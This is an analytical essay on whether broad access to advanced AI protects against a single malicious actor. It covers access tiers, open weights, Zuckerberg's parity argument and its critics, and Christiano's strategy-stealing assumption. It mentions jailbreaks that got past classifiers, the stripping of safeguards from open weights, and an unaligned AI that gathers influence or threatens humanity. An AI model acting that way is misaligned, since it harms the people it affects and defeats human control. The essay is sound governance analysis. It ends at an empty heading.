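# Whether broad access to advanced AI reduces the advantage of a single malicious actor

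## What broad access means, and what it is supposed to prevent

Whether broad access to advanced AI makes people safer from a single malicious actor is disputed in AI safety and governance. In a simple case, one person has an AI that can break into almost any computer system, and nobody else has anything like it. The dispute is over whether the danger would go away if everyone else got the same AI. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, used this case in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026) and said that computer systems would end up more secure than they are now. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) had earlier taken the opposing view of the most capable systems, concluding that some would be too risky to publish for anyone to download, at least at first.

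Broad access means that most people and organisations can use AI systems as strong, or nearly as strong, as any that exist. The parity view is the claim that broad access keeps any one actor from gaining a dangerous advantage through AI. In this claim, "access" can refer to several quite different arrangements, and "dangerous" to several quite different outcomes.

### Four kinds of access

A current AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that its developer produces by training. Running the model requires a copy of the weights and enough computing power, so anyone without both depends on someone who has them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into seven levels, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models released with all their code and training data. Four broader kinds of access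 cover the cases that matter to the parity view: internal use by the developer, restricted access, a public service with safeguards, and open weights.

Every model starts out in internal use. The developer's staff can run it as much as their computing power allows, with whatever safeguards the company chooses, and usually only the developer can monitor or stop them. Anthropic, a leading American developer, describes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) what engineers did with its two newest models before their November release. One task, converting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, took 30 hours. Earlier in the year, another unreleased Anthropic model had taken 11 days to do the same task, according to *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026). Outsiders can examine such work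 only if the developer invites them, as Anthropic did in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), where it promised to let US government partners test certain models before release.

Under restricted access, approved people or organisations send requests to a model whose weights they never hold, so the developer can monitor their use and cut off their access. Claude Mythos 5.2 works this way. Organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research apply to Anthropic, and those it accepts get a model with looser limits on both subjects. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* gave access to a predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, to companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was to give defenders a head start, a period in which they have a capability that attackers do not yet have. Axios' *Anthropic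 releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that OpenAI gives unrestricted use of its models with strong hacking abilities only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

A still narrower form of access gives customers the model's results without direct control of the model. Since August 2026, some business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their own code and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs. They cannot ask it for an exploit, code that uses a flaw to break in. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest uses come from people who can steer the model directly.

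Most people use AI through a public service with safeguards. Anyone can open an account and send requests, through an app or from their own software, and the provider screens them. Deutscher reports that Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, but that its safeguards block most questions about research biology and many about cybersecurity, which another Anthropic model answers instead. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, do much of the screening. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who finds a small gap in the filter still doesn't reach anything dangerous. Techniques for getting past such filters are called jailbreaks, and Anthropic concedes that it is probably impossible to make a model immune to all of them.

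The provider can also shut off a public service. On 12 June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the current versions, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored public access to Fable on 1 July. People who use a hosted model therefore depend on both the company and any government with power over it.

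Open weights remove that dependence because once the developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and alter the model without asking. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its strongest open-weight model in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* and promised to release the weights by 4 November. They appeared as promised on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

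People who have the weights can remove the safeguards. Seger and colleagues give the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose content filter users can remove by deleting one line of code. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples, and no provider would notice if those examples taught it something dangerous. No one can recall the model after its weights are released. A site like Hugging Face can delete its copy, which Bengio and colleagues count as a real barrier for casual users, but a determined person can get a copy from somebody who saved it.

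That leaves the developer with control only before publication. Moonshot says it removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for its open release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the published version 81%, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, 33.3%. Removing the material lowered the score by about a tenth, and the published version still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, though Moonshot says it is behind the best closed models.

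Only a public service or open weights can reach most people, so only these can count as broad access, each in a different sense. Since June 2026, except during the weeks of the suspension, anybody with an account has been able to use the same underlying model as the organisations that Anthropic vets. But a member of the public who wants its help to break into a computer runs into the safeguards. So even if everyone has the same AI in the sense of the same weights, they don't all have the ability that matters in the opening case, which is getting its help to break into computers.

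### Who the malicious actor might be

A malicious actor is anyone who tries to use AI to do serious harm to others or to gain power over them against their will. The definition excludes accidents and AI systems that pursue aims nobody gave them. It includes actors ranging from a person working alone to a government.

A lone person has their own skill, limited money and whatever access the public has. They can still do a lot with these, because using a model costs far less than making one. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest version of Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta released in 2023, cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train and about $4 an hour to run on rented processors. They thought a graduate course in machine learning taught enough to fine-tune a model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly forty times as many weights as that Llama model, so it costs more per hour to run,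 but someone else has still paid for the training.

A criminal group can split the work among specialists and pay for it with money from earlier crimes. It can also trade with other criminals. Seger and colleagues cite evidence from online forums that jailbreaks and purpose-built malicious tools were already spreading among cybercriminals in 2023.

The leaders of an AI company start with a much larger advantage. They can use each model internally before anyone else has it, they have the computing power to run it on a large scale (Anthropic's 30-hour Fermat project used 1,000 AI agents in parallel), and they decide who else gets it and when. Zuckerberg, who is one of these leaders, writes that the chief executives of all the leading laboratories "currently have extensive authority over model releases". Leaders who turned malicious would still have the company's staff and machines at their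 disposal.

A state can build advanced AI, buy it or pressure a company that has it, and it also has police, intelligence services and armed forces. It can reduce others' access too, as the export order of June 2026 did in a day. A lone person could hardly attempt surveillance and population control, which Seger and colleagues list among the misuses of AI.

### Domination, concealment and catastrophe

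Supporters of the parity view expect broad access to prevent three outcomes. One is domination, in which a single actor becomes so strong that the others cannot resist it even together.

Another is a concealed edge, an advantage in models, discoveries or plans that others do not know one actor has. A developer may have a stronger model than it has released, but an actor can also have a concealed edge while using the same AI as others. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about. An actor that finds such a flaw and keeps it secret has an undefended way into the program. Domination does not require secrecy, since a state with an openly superior army can dominate its neighbours.

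Another danger is catastrophe, in which one actor causes harm on an enormous scale. Seger and colleagues cite earlier work by Shevlane and others that roughly sets the threshold at, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Domination depends on relative advantage, which is how much more an actor can do than those who oppose it. Catastrophe depends on capacity for harm, which is how much damage an actor can do before others can stop it, whatever its rank among them. If everybody's abilities grow by the same factor, relative advantage stays the same, but capacity for harm may change. For example, if a hundred people can each do ten times what they could before, none of them has gained on the others, yet each may now be able to do ten times the damage, or less damage than before if the other ninety-nine can now stop it much sooner.

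An epidemic is the standard example of how one person could kill a great many people without dominating anyone. Suppose that everyone has the same AI, and one person uses it to make and release a contagious virus. This person is no stronger than anyone else and commands nobody, but the virus copies itself. If each case leads to two more every five days, a single infection produces about a thousand new cases in the tenth round, on day 50, and about a million in the twentieth, on day 100. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the same mechanism, in which a biological agent that replicates quickly multiplies the damage before effective countermeasures are ready. Everyone else's AI may help them design a vaccine, but the number of cases keeps doubling while they design, test and deliver it.

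Defenders might fail to stop an attack even if they have better AI than the attacker. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that a very capable system for predicting proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker system helped to create. The argument does not depend on whether AI can in fact enable a lone person to make a working virus, which is a separate factual question. It requires only that an attack could spread faster than people can respond.

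The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to carry out an attack compared with preventing or withstanding it. The term comes from strategic and military studies, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines it by how much each side has to invest to win. The balance can differ between kinds of attack. Writers also use the term for the stability of a rivalry or the extent of the damage, so *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that a single definition is probably not feasible.

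## The argument that equal access keeps everyone in check

### From OpenAI's founding to Meta's essay

An early version of the parity view came from OpenAI, which Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015. The founders wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", as quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). The journalist Steven Levy asked Musk and Altman whether they would be empowering "Dr. Evil" if he used their work. Scott Alexander quoted their answers at length and disagreed with them in his December 2015 post *Should AI Be Open?*, on the blog Slate Star Codex.

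Altman replied that most people are good and that together they restrain the few who aren't. He expected AI to work the same way, with a great many AIs stopping the occasional bad actor. He worried more about a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if Dr. Evil got hold of it. Musk agreed, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes him in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) as saying that "the best defense against the misuse of AI" is to give it to as many people as possible. Musk argued that if everyone had AI powers, no person or small group could have "AI superpower".

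Altman also promised that OpenAI would make everything it developed available to everyone. But people who adapted the work could keep their versions private, so someone could still gain an advantage without others knowing.

The promise soon weakened, and within a month of OpenAI's founding, "available to everyone" had started to mean that everyone could use the product. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, emailed Musk to object that open-sourcing AI was no panacea (Internal Tech Emails, *Steve Jobs and hiring*, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI with Musk, then wrote to him that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He thought everyone should benefit from the finished AI, but that OpenAI didn't have to share the science. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published this exchange after Musk sued the company.

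Mark Zuckerberg later used the argument to defend publishing the models themselves. In a 2024 blog post that Fortune (2025) quotes, he wrote that open source would keep power from concentrating in a few companies and help society deploy AI more evenly and safely. Altman still holds a version of the view. In *Our principles* (2026), he wrote that it is much better for people to hold power in a decentralised way than for a handful of companies to control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. But he could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience".

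On 24 July 2026 Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter signed by more than 250 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a reply. Much of the letter is about competition and cost, but the signatories also make a case about security. They admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable strength to detect attacks, simulate them and respond, and that open models let many separate teams find and repair flaws.

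Zuckerberg's essay followed on 10 August. He had published a shorter version in *The Wall Street Journal* in late July. In *The Valley Is Terrified of AI*, Battelle (2026) grouped that version with warnings from the heads of Microsoft and Palantir that the leading laboratories could not be trusted with so much power. On the day the essay appeared, Meta also announced that it was opening the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). PPC Land, a trade publication, counted 23 uses of the phrase "balance of power" in the essay. Zuckerberg thinks no single superintelligence could be good for everyone, because people's values conflict and it would have to favour some over others. He would rather give everyone their own superintelligence and let people with competing interests restrain one another, as they do in a democracy or a market.

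### The five premises

Nobody in this line of writers sets the argument out step by step. Put together, their statements rest on five premises.

1. Danger comes from relative advantage. Altman feared one AI far stronger than all the rest, and Zuckerberg fears one person who can break into anything while nobody else can. The premise concerns domination and, where the advantage is secret, a concealed edge.
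2. Broad access removes that advantage. When everyone has the same AI, no one has a better one. This again bears on domination, and it prevents a concealed edge only where the edge would have been a better model.
3. Well-meaning people outnumber malicious ones and command more computing power. Altman relied on numbers. Zuckerberg adds that defenders, with more computing power, can get much more intelligence out of the same models. This bears on domination, and on catastrophe if the majority can act in time.
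4. People can defend themselves with the same capability that others use to attack. An AI that finds a flaw in a program can help to repair it. Catastrophe is the outcome at stake here, since the premise is about stopping harm and makes no reference to who is strongest.
5. Many equal observers expose hidden moves. The signatories of the July letter write that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while a broad community can examine open ones. This bears on the concealed edge.

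The argument is most convincing about domination, which depends on an advantage over others that broad access might remove. It needs much more support when applied to catastrophe, which a person can cause without any such advantage. Safety then depends on whether the well-meaning majority can use their AI to stop the damage in time.

The claim about computing power also fits poorly with the idea of equality. In the essay Meta published, Zuckerberg writes that defenders must always have "a greater balance of power and resources". He wants AI companies to give the government versions of new models that are still being trained, along with engineers to help it repair critical systems. He also allows that the government might need "some period of advantage". So he is proposing that everyone should have AI and that defenders should have more of it. This is easier to defend than pure parity, but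 it makes safety depend on the defenders' lead, which broad access doesn't create by itself.

The idea that observers will expose hidden moves is the least developed part of the argument. The July letter is about people who examine a model, but studying published weights doesn't reveal what someone else is doing with a private copy. Zuckerberg also promises users a private mode in which not even Meta can see what they do. He wants AI companies to help the police identify people who misuse their systems, but he doesn't explain how a company could do both.

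### The lawyer and the hacker

Zuckerberg supports the argument with thought experiments. In one of them, a single person has a superintelligent lawyer, which gives that person an unfair advantage in court even when they are in the wrong. If everyone had such a lawyer, he argues, justice would be fairer and more efficient than it is today, when one side often has more skill and money than the other.

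Equally skilled lawyers can plausibly keep each other in check because of how a court works. A neutral judge decides the case, and rules settle what counts as evidence. Each side hears the other's case and can answer it before the verdict. If a brilliant lawyer leads the judge away from the merits, an equally brilliant opponent can correct that. Moving first gains a party very little, because the court waits for the reply. The state then enforces the verdict, regardless of which side has the better lawyer.

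Jeremy Daly, a consultant who helps companies build AI into their products, doubts that the argument holds even in court. In *The Future is for Everyone Meta* (2026), he points out that courts have crowded schedules and that outcomes still depend on evidence and money. Two AIs could flood each other with motions and demands for documents, he argues, making the fight more expensive without changing who wins. That goes too far, because a tenant who has no lawyer today and faces a landlord who has one might well start winning. But Daly has a good point about money. Meta plans to auction extra computing power, so a rich litigant could pay for their AI to do far more work on the case than a poor litigant's.

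An attack has hardly any of the features that make the court case work. Someone breaking into a hospital's computers chooses the hospital and the hour, gives no notice, and follows no rules of procedure. No judge asks whether the attacker deserves to get in. The attacker may already have copied or destroyed the records before the hospital's AI detects anything. Equal skill doesn't cancel out here, because the two sides aren't answering each other's moves in turn. As Daly puts it, attackers pick the time and the target, while defenders have to protect everything all the time.

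Some kinds of attack come closer to a court case, because an institution gives the victim time to respond or can punish the attacker later. A bank that holds a suspicious transfer for a day gives its customer a chance to object before the money is gone. The police can catch an attacker afterwards, and the prospect of punishment deters people who expect to be identified and care what happens to them. The defender's AI may make good use of a delay, but it relies on an institution to provide one.

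Zuckerberg's other thought experiment is about an AI that can break into almost any computer system. He expects systems to end up more secure than today if everybody has it, because people would use it to strengthen and update them. He starts with a world in which only one person has the AI, but then compares universal access with the present, in which nobody has it. Universal access could easily be better than a monopoly and still be worse than the present. It could also be worse than giving the AI to the people who maintain important software some months before everyone else.

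Suppose everyone receives the AI on the same morning. The company that makes a widely used program asks the AI for a list of the program's flaws, and so does a criminal. Both may find the same flaw within a minute. The criminal can use it at once, but the company has to write a repair, test it and send it out, and then every hospital and water utility that runs the program has to install it. AI can speed up most of this, but a hospital still can't restart its machines in the middle of an operation. The outcome for each hospital depends on whether it installs the repair before the criminal attacks, and the thought experiment leaves that out.

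Defenders could still come out ahead in the long run, since a repaired flaw stays repaired. Zuckerberg expects his claim to become "definitively true" once AI makes most of the world's code verifiably secure. For the near term, he proposes that AI companies use early versions of new models to help the government strengthen critical systems. This sensible proposal would give defenders a head start, but only by giving some people access before others.

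He also writes that widely used open-source software has proved more secure because more people can find and fix its weaknesses, and that the company Hugging Face used open models to patch vulnerabilities during a recent security incident. But the record of open-source software is a weaker guide to AI models than it looks. When a volunteer fixes a flaw in an open-source program, the fix goes into the shared version and protects everyone who updates. Someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model creates another copy, which no volunteer can repair. Openness helps correct mistakes that a model's users want fixed, but it doesn't stop a user who wants the dangerous version.

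### Early objections

Alexander opened his 2015 reply to OpenAI with a parable. In the 1920s, some wealthy people fear that the first nation to build an atomic bomb will rule the world. They discover a way for anyone to build one from Model T engine parts, although a small mistake in building it will usually destroy half the planet. They post the instructions to every household. This prevents any country from monopolising the bomb, but everyone is dead within a week.

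In the parable, Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral are racing to build an advanced AI. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could get out of control, and will test it for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral only cares about finishing first, skips the tests, and so wins any fair race. Dr. Good can win only with an unfair advantage, such as recruiting the best researchers. If Dr. Good publishes each discovery, that advantage disappears. Dr. Amoral can download the work and run it untested, so the most careless person in the world determines how soon the AI is run.

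Dr. Amoral is careless rather than malicious, but the same reasoning applies to malice, because when everyone has the means, one person can act regardless of what the others decide. Alexander also argues that the danger from Dr. Evil depends on how quickly AI improves. If it improves slowly, a government will notice someone who is becoming a quarter as powerful as it is and will act, so there is little need to give everyone AI as a defense. If AI can make its user stronger than the US military before the government notices, then Dr. Evil is a danger, and OpenAI shouldn't be giving him its research.

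This works only if the government can be trusted with the power it keeps. Someone who fears domination by a state will not be reassured that it crushes its rivals early. Alexander grants that he would prefer a limited constitutional government to rule by one of Google's founders, but he thinks human extinction would be far worse than either. He limits his objection to the case where AI leaps from far below human ability to far above it in a very short time and is hard to control. If progress is slow and control is easy, he writes on Slate Star Codex, people do have to worry about who controls the AIs, and OpenAI's approach makes the most sense.

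Bostrom examines the same trade-off in more detail. He defines openness as publishing code, algorithms and ideas as soon as practical. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ only in their data and computing power, so more of them end up close to the front. This makes a single developer less likely to monopolise AI, which is the benefit Musk had in mind, but it also makes it harder for developers to delay for safety. If making an AI safe takes six months after the rest of it works, a developer with a shorter lead must skip the work or lose the lead. It faces the same choice if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. More competitors also make it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

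Zuckerberg's essay illustrates this pressure. He writes that companies copy one another's innovations within months, that a lead of even two months is incredibly valuable, and that delaying American releases by a month could add significant risk. If those figures are right, no company could spend six months on safety unless its rivals did too. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, argues that Meta now puts this pressure on other companies. In September, Altman, Amodei and Musk all called for AI development to proceed at a measured pace, and Zuckerberg answered that markets already give companies enough reason to keep their products under control. However, Meta caught up partly by spending billions of dollars, so its rise is better evidence of the effects of close competition than of openness.

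Openness may not even reduce the risk of monopoly. Bostrom considers a case where advanced AI lacks only one final idea. Openness would then make a small group more likely to take control of the future, because the group could add the missing idea to everything others had published. Under closed development, any group would have to make every discovery itself, so a large organisation would have far better odds than a small one. If computing power is the scarce resource instead, openness shifts influence towards whoever already has the money to buy it, which in his view would include governments and existing elites.

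He also doubts that many AIs would hold one another in check. Openness makes it more likely that AIs will descend from the same published design, and those that do may share the same flaw. He draws an analogy to modern humans, whose competition with one another did little for the other human species that once lived beside them. A balance between rival AIs might last if a state were powerful enough to regulate them and enforce the law. He compares ordinary people without such a state to the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which had to attach themselves to a strong power and hope that it won.

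### The comparison with guns

David Wroe, a fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, compares Zuckerberg's argument to the American gun-rights slogan that it takes an armed good person to stop an armed bad one. In *Balance of terror*, published by Open Forum in August 2026, he imagines giving very big guns to all 8.3 billion people in the hope that the good ones will outshoot the bad ones.

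The comparison with guns understates AI's usefulness for defence. A gun can't stop a bullet, so its owner can only threaten an attacker or shoot back. A person with a capable AI can repair a flaw so that an attack fails no matter who tries it, and publishing the repair protects strangers too. People also use AI for many things unrelated to fighting, as Wroe grants. He appeals to gun-death statistics but gives none, and they couldn't settle a question about software anyway.

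But Wroe is criticizing the step from "most people are good" to "people are safe", and the comparison is fair for that purpose. Ninety-nine armed, decent people standing around one murderer may well stop a second killing, but they can't stop the first if they don't see it coming. Zuckerberg uses a similar analogy himself. He writes that people in a free society have tools that can do harm, but the police and the military have more weapons. In that analogy, a stronger institution keeps the peace, and arming all citizens equally would not.

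Wroe also sees no reason to expect that billions of people would easily reach a stable balance. Strategists spent whole careers during the Cold War looking for one between two nuclear powers. Even if such a balance exists, the world could suffer severe damage before reaching it.

The comparison with guns understates the danger of a contagious virus, which copies itself and spreads. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, Casey Newton makes a similar argument, complaining that Zuckerberg never explains how a balance of power would handle an irreversible harm such as an engineered pandemic. Zuckerberg does separately propose controls on physical materials and faster approval of cures to address biological risks, but those measures would be useful whether or not everyone had the same AI.

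### The danger in restricting access

Supporters of broad access answer that restriction is dangerous too, because whoever decides who gets the strongest AI can keep it. Zuckerberg writes that the most dangerous scenario for humanity's control over AI is one in which the leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however responsible their reasons sound. The July letter adds that if everyone relies on a few closed models, each one becomes a single point of failure. An intruder who breached one of them could do damage far beyond the company that owns it. OpenAI argues in a 2026 statement of its plans that when power is widely spread, more of the world can help build its defences.

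The critics accept much of this. Newton calls the concentration of AI power terrifying, and Bostrom counts a lower risk of monopoly as a possible advantage of openness. But Wroe and Daly deny that the only options are giving everyone full access to AI and leaving it to a small elite. Wroe wants elected governments to regulate AI. Daly lists independent audits, rules for high-risk uses and liability for companies whose products cause harm.

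These are real alternatives, but Wroe dismisses the worry too quickly when he says that nobody wants unlimited access for governments and none for individuals. Anthropic and OpenAI already reserve their models' strongest hacking abilities for organisations they have vetted, including some government bodies, and in June 2026 a government order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone. A government that writes the rules on access might itself use AI to dominate. Elections are a partial safeguard, and they don't protect people in other countries.

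Meta's plan may not spread power very far. Yank-Jacobs notes that Meta is one of five companies that own two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Daly objects that billions of people would be using one company's agents, on its machines and under its rules. Zuckerberg has given Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for new models, but he holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so he controls who the directors are.

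Open weights would answer Daly's objection better than a hosted service would, because Meta can't take back a model that people run on their own machines. But nobody could take it back from a malicious user either.

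## Whether a majority can copy a malicious actor's strategy

If nobody can take an AI away from a malicious user, other people's safety depends on what they can do with their own copies. One hope is that they can copy the malicious user's strategy. When a small group finds a good way to gain money or power, the rest of the world could split into groups of the same size and do the same, leaving the small group no further ahead than it started. This is the most exact form of the parity view, and it has been proved for a simplified world.

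### A game with a fixed total

Jessica Taylor proved the theorem in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, and Paul Christiano (2019) used it in an argument about a future with advanced AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action, and the rules then divide a fixed total of 1 among the players, with no share below zero. A player's share depends on everyone's actions and may also depend on some fact about the world that no player knows. The game is symmetric if, whenever two players swap actions, they also swap shares and everyone else's share stays the same.

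Suppose some players form a coalition and choose a policy, which may pick actions at random with set probabilities. Everyone else forms a second coalition at least k times as large, where k is a whole number. Taylor shows that if the larger coalition knows the smaller one's policy, it can secure an expected share of at least k/(k + 1).

To copy a smaller coalition's strategy, the larger coalition splits into k groups of the smaller one's size, and each group independently follows the smaller coalition's policy. Any players left over do as they like. In a symmetric game, the k + 1 groups must all expect the same share because they are the same size and play the same way. The shares add up to 1, so the smaller coalition can expect at most 1/(k + 1), and the larger one gets the rest. The larger coalition doesn't need to know which actions are good, because it copies any good action the smaller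 one has found.

The guarantee is weaker when the majority is slim. In a game with five players, each starts with a fifth of the total and picks red or blue. Everyone in the larger group then gives a tenth of the total to each person in the smaller group. Two players who agree to pick different colours will together end up with at least half, whatever the other three do. Those three are a majority, but they can make only one copy of the pair, with one player left over. This problem doesn't arise when 99 players face a single opponent, because they can make exactly 99 copies of that opponent.

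### From the game to the world

Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption applies this reasoning to the real world. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one that pursues aims people didn't intend) could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to use it for, which matters to him because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. Rohin Shah, commenting on Christiano's post, pointed out that malicious actors might create such an AI deliberately, and the argument works the same way if the opponent is a person whose AI follows instructions.

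Suppose a malicious actor controls 1% of the world's resources, including computing power, and everyone else is divided into 99 groups that control 1% each. The actor's AI works out that the best way to gain influence is, for example, to invest in power stations, and the other groups' AIs work out the same thing. By symmetry, each of the hundred groups expects 1% of the eventual influence, so the actor has gained no advantage over the others. As Christiano puts it, an AI that serves its users can copy this kind of strategy exactly, except that the money goes into a different bank account.

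Strategies that rely on allies are harder to copy. Someone who prefers to do business with people who share their values gains more when there are many such people. A majority can therefore copy a minority's alliances, but not vice versa. Christiano also imagines a parliament whose obscure rules allow manoeuvres that favour one set of values. People on the other side can't use the same manoeuvres, though they may be able to set up a different parliament.

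The example gives the parity view only limited support. It starts with well-meaning people in control of 99% of the resources, which is a much stronger condition than everyone having the same model. Its conclusion is also about shares of influence, so it applies to domination but doesn't rule out catastrophe, since the malicious actor still has its 1% at the end and can use it to kill people.

Christiano thinks the assumption is not strictly true, but close enough that people can act as if it were while they look for the places where it fails. Of the 23 readers who put a probability on that claim on the post's page, 18 chose a figure below 50%. The group was small and self-selected, so the count is mainly evidence that the assumption is contested even among people who had read about it.

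### Where copying fails

Christiano lists eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. In a comment, Lukas Finnveden sorted them by the condition they break: the real world isn't zero-sum, some aims are easier to pursue than others, and people want things besides influence.

Threats work because the total isn't fixed. Nobody in Taylor's game can destroy the prize, but in one of Christiano's examples, 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get an even split. If the whole world is worth 100, the other 99% keep 50 by giving in. If they refuse, they keep 99 when the threat is a bluff and nothing when it is real. Giving in is better for them on average if they think the threat has more than a 49/99 chance (about 49.5%) of being real.

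The majority can't use the same threat, because the minority has only 1% to hand over and the majority would risk its 99% to gain it. Splitting into 99 groups that each make the same demand doesn't help either. A hundred groups can't all have half the world, and if one of them carries out its threat, they all lose everything. A firm rule of never giving in would make threats useless to anyone who only wants a larger share, but it wouldn't stop someone who is willing to carry out the threat anyway. Christiano has no strong view on how serious this problem is, though he could imagine it being a big deal.

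Recklessness also gives an advantage only because everything can be lost. An actor who doesn't mind if the world ends can use methods that are productive but dangerous. Suppose one such method carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. If 99 careful groups copied it to keep up, and the risks were independent, the chance that everyone survived would fall from 99% to about 37%. Copying would keep the groups' shares equal but make catastrophe much more likely.

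Christiano doesn't think recklessness matters much, because it is far easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. He grants that fewer people are trying to cause it than are being reckless, but doubts that the difference is large enough to make accidents the greater danger. Wei Dai, who commented on the post, noted that some people want everyone dead, for example to end all suffering, and could build AIs with that goal. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage. Copying gives no protection against them, because they don't want a share and the theorem only limits how large a share an opponent can get.

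Human fragility breaks the symmetry between a majority and a malicious actor, because the same action can affect them differently. An AI that cares only about making paperclips, Christiano's usual example of an alien aim, could threaten people with an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems they live on. People can't threaten the AI in the same way, because it doesn't need food or air. He adds that machines might instead be the more vulnerable side, because they depend on complicated infrastructure. The asymmetry is smaller with a human attacker, who also has a body to protect, but it remains if the attacker is vaccinated or prepared to die.

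Persuasion can also give a malicious actor an advantage that the majority can't copy. A simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, may be easier to spread than subtler values, even if everyone has equally persuasive AIs. Christiano credits Wei Dai with stressing this problem and thinks it matters even before AI becomes very powerful. If an AI does whatever its user wants, an attacker can also change what the AI does by persuading the user to want something else. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under strict controls, but few would accept living that way.

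A lone attacker needs nobody's agreement, which is an advantage over a majority that has to coordinate. Taylor's proof requires each of the 99 groups to carry out the opponent's policy as well as the opponent does. A gang with one simple aim needs little discussion, but the other 99% are billions of people with different aims, who would have to decide how to share what they gain. Christiano suggests that they could hold lotteries for control of the pooled resources, divide the gains equitably, or let members vote to overrule certain uses. He expects such arrangements to work well enough, but Wei Dai replied that coordination might stay hard even in the long run. The arrangements also take time to set up, which people may not have during an attack.

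The last group of failures arises because most people care about more than influence. If the malicious actor spends its whole 1% share on gaining influence while everyone else spends a tenth of their 99%, the actor makes about 9% of the total effort and might end up with about 9% of the influence. That is nine times its original share, gained without a better AI. Christiano regards this as a one-time gain that a majority could recover by taxing people who save.

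Scruples about methods are a harder problem. Decent people won't copy blackmail even if it is the most effective way to gain influence. Christiano accepts that strong scruples probably break the assumption, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone who lacks them. Wei Dai suggested that an opponent might even choose a cruel strategy because others would refuse to copy it, though Christiano wasn't sure this was possible. Scruples might rarely matter in Christiano's original setting, where an AI collects resources for some odd purpose, but they matter much more against a malicious person, who is by definition willing to harm others.

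### Strategies that people don't understand

Wei Dai also raised the possibility that an opponent's AI could come up with a long-term plan that other people can't observe or understand. Their own AIs might be no help if they only carry out instructions that their users can follow. This difficulty is more basic because the majority in Taylor's game has to know the opponent's policy before it can copy it.

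Christiano answered that he didn't mean literal copying. The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by using one that the opponent could have used. People's AIs don't need to see the opponent's plan, he argued, because they can search for good plans with the same method as the opponent's AI. If the AIs on both sides are equally capable, they should find about equally good plans.

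Wei Dai objected that the opponent's AI plans directly for a definite goal, whereas a helpful AI waits for people to tell it what to pursue next. If he played chess against a superhuman AI, he might know that it was taking up better positions, but he could respond only by handing every decision to an AI of his own that plays directly to win. Christiano thought that an AI could look for plans that are useful for many different long-term goals, get its user into a strong position, and ask later what the user wants to do with it. In his view, a user who can see that rivals are gathering more useful resources will want the AI to do what the rivals are doing.

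This is a good reply to the charge that people can't find the strategy, but it means that people who keep up have handed their AIs every choice except the final one about what the influence is for. In *AI #181*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) turns this into an objection to Zuckerberg, arguing that if everyone has the same superintelligence, anyone who doesn't give up control to it loses to those who do, even if alignment and misuse are both solved. How far he is right depends on how much people lose by pausing for human judgment, which is very little in a courtroom but could be everything in a fast-moving cyberattack.

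### Stopping a minority without copying it

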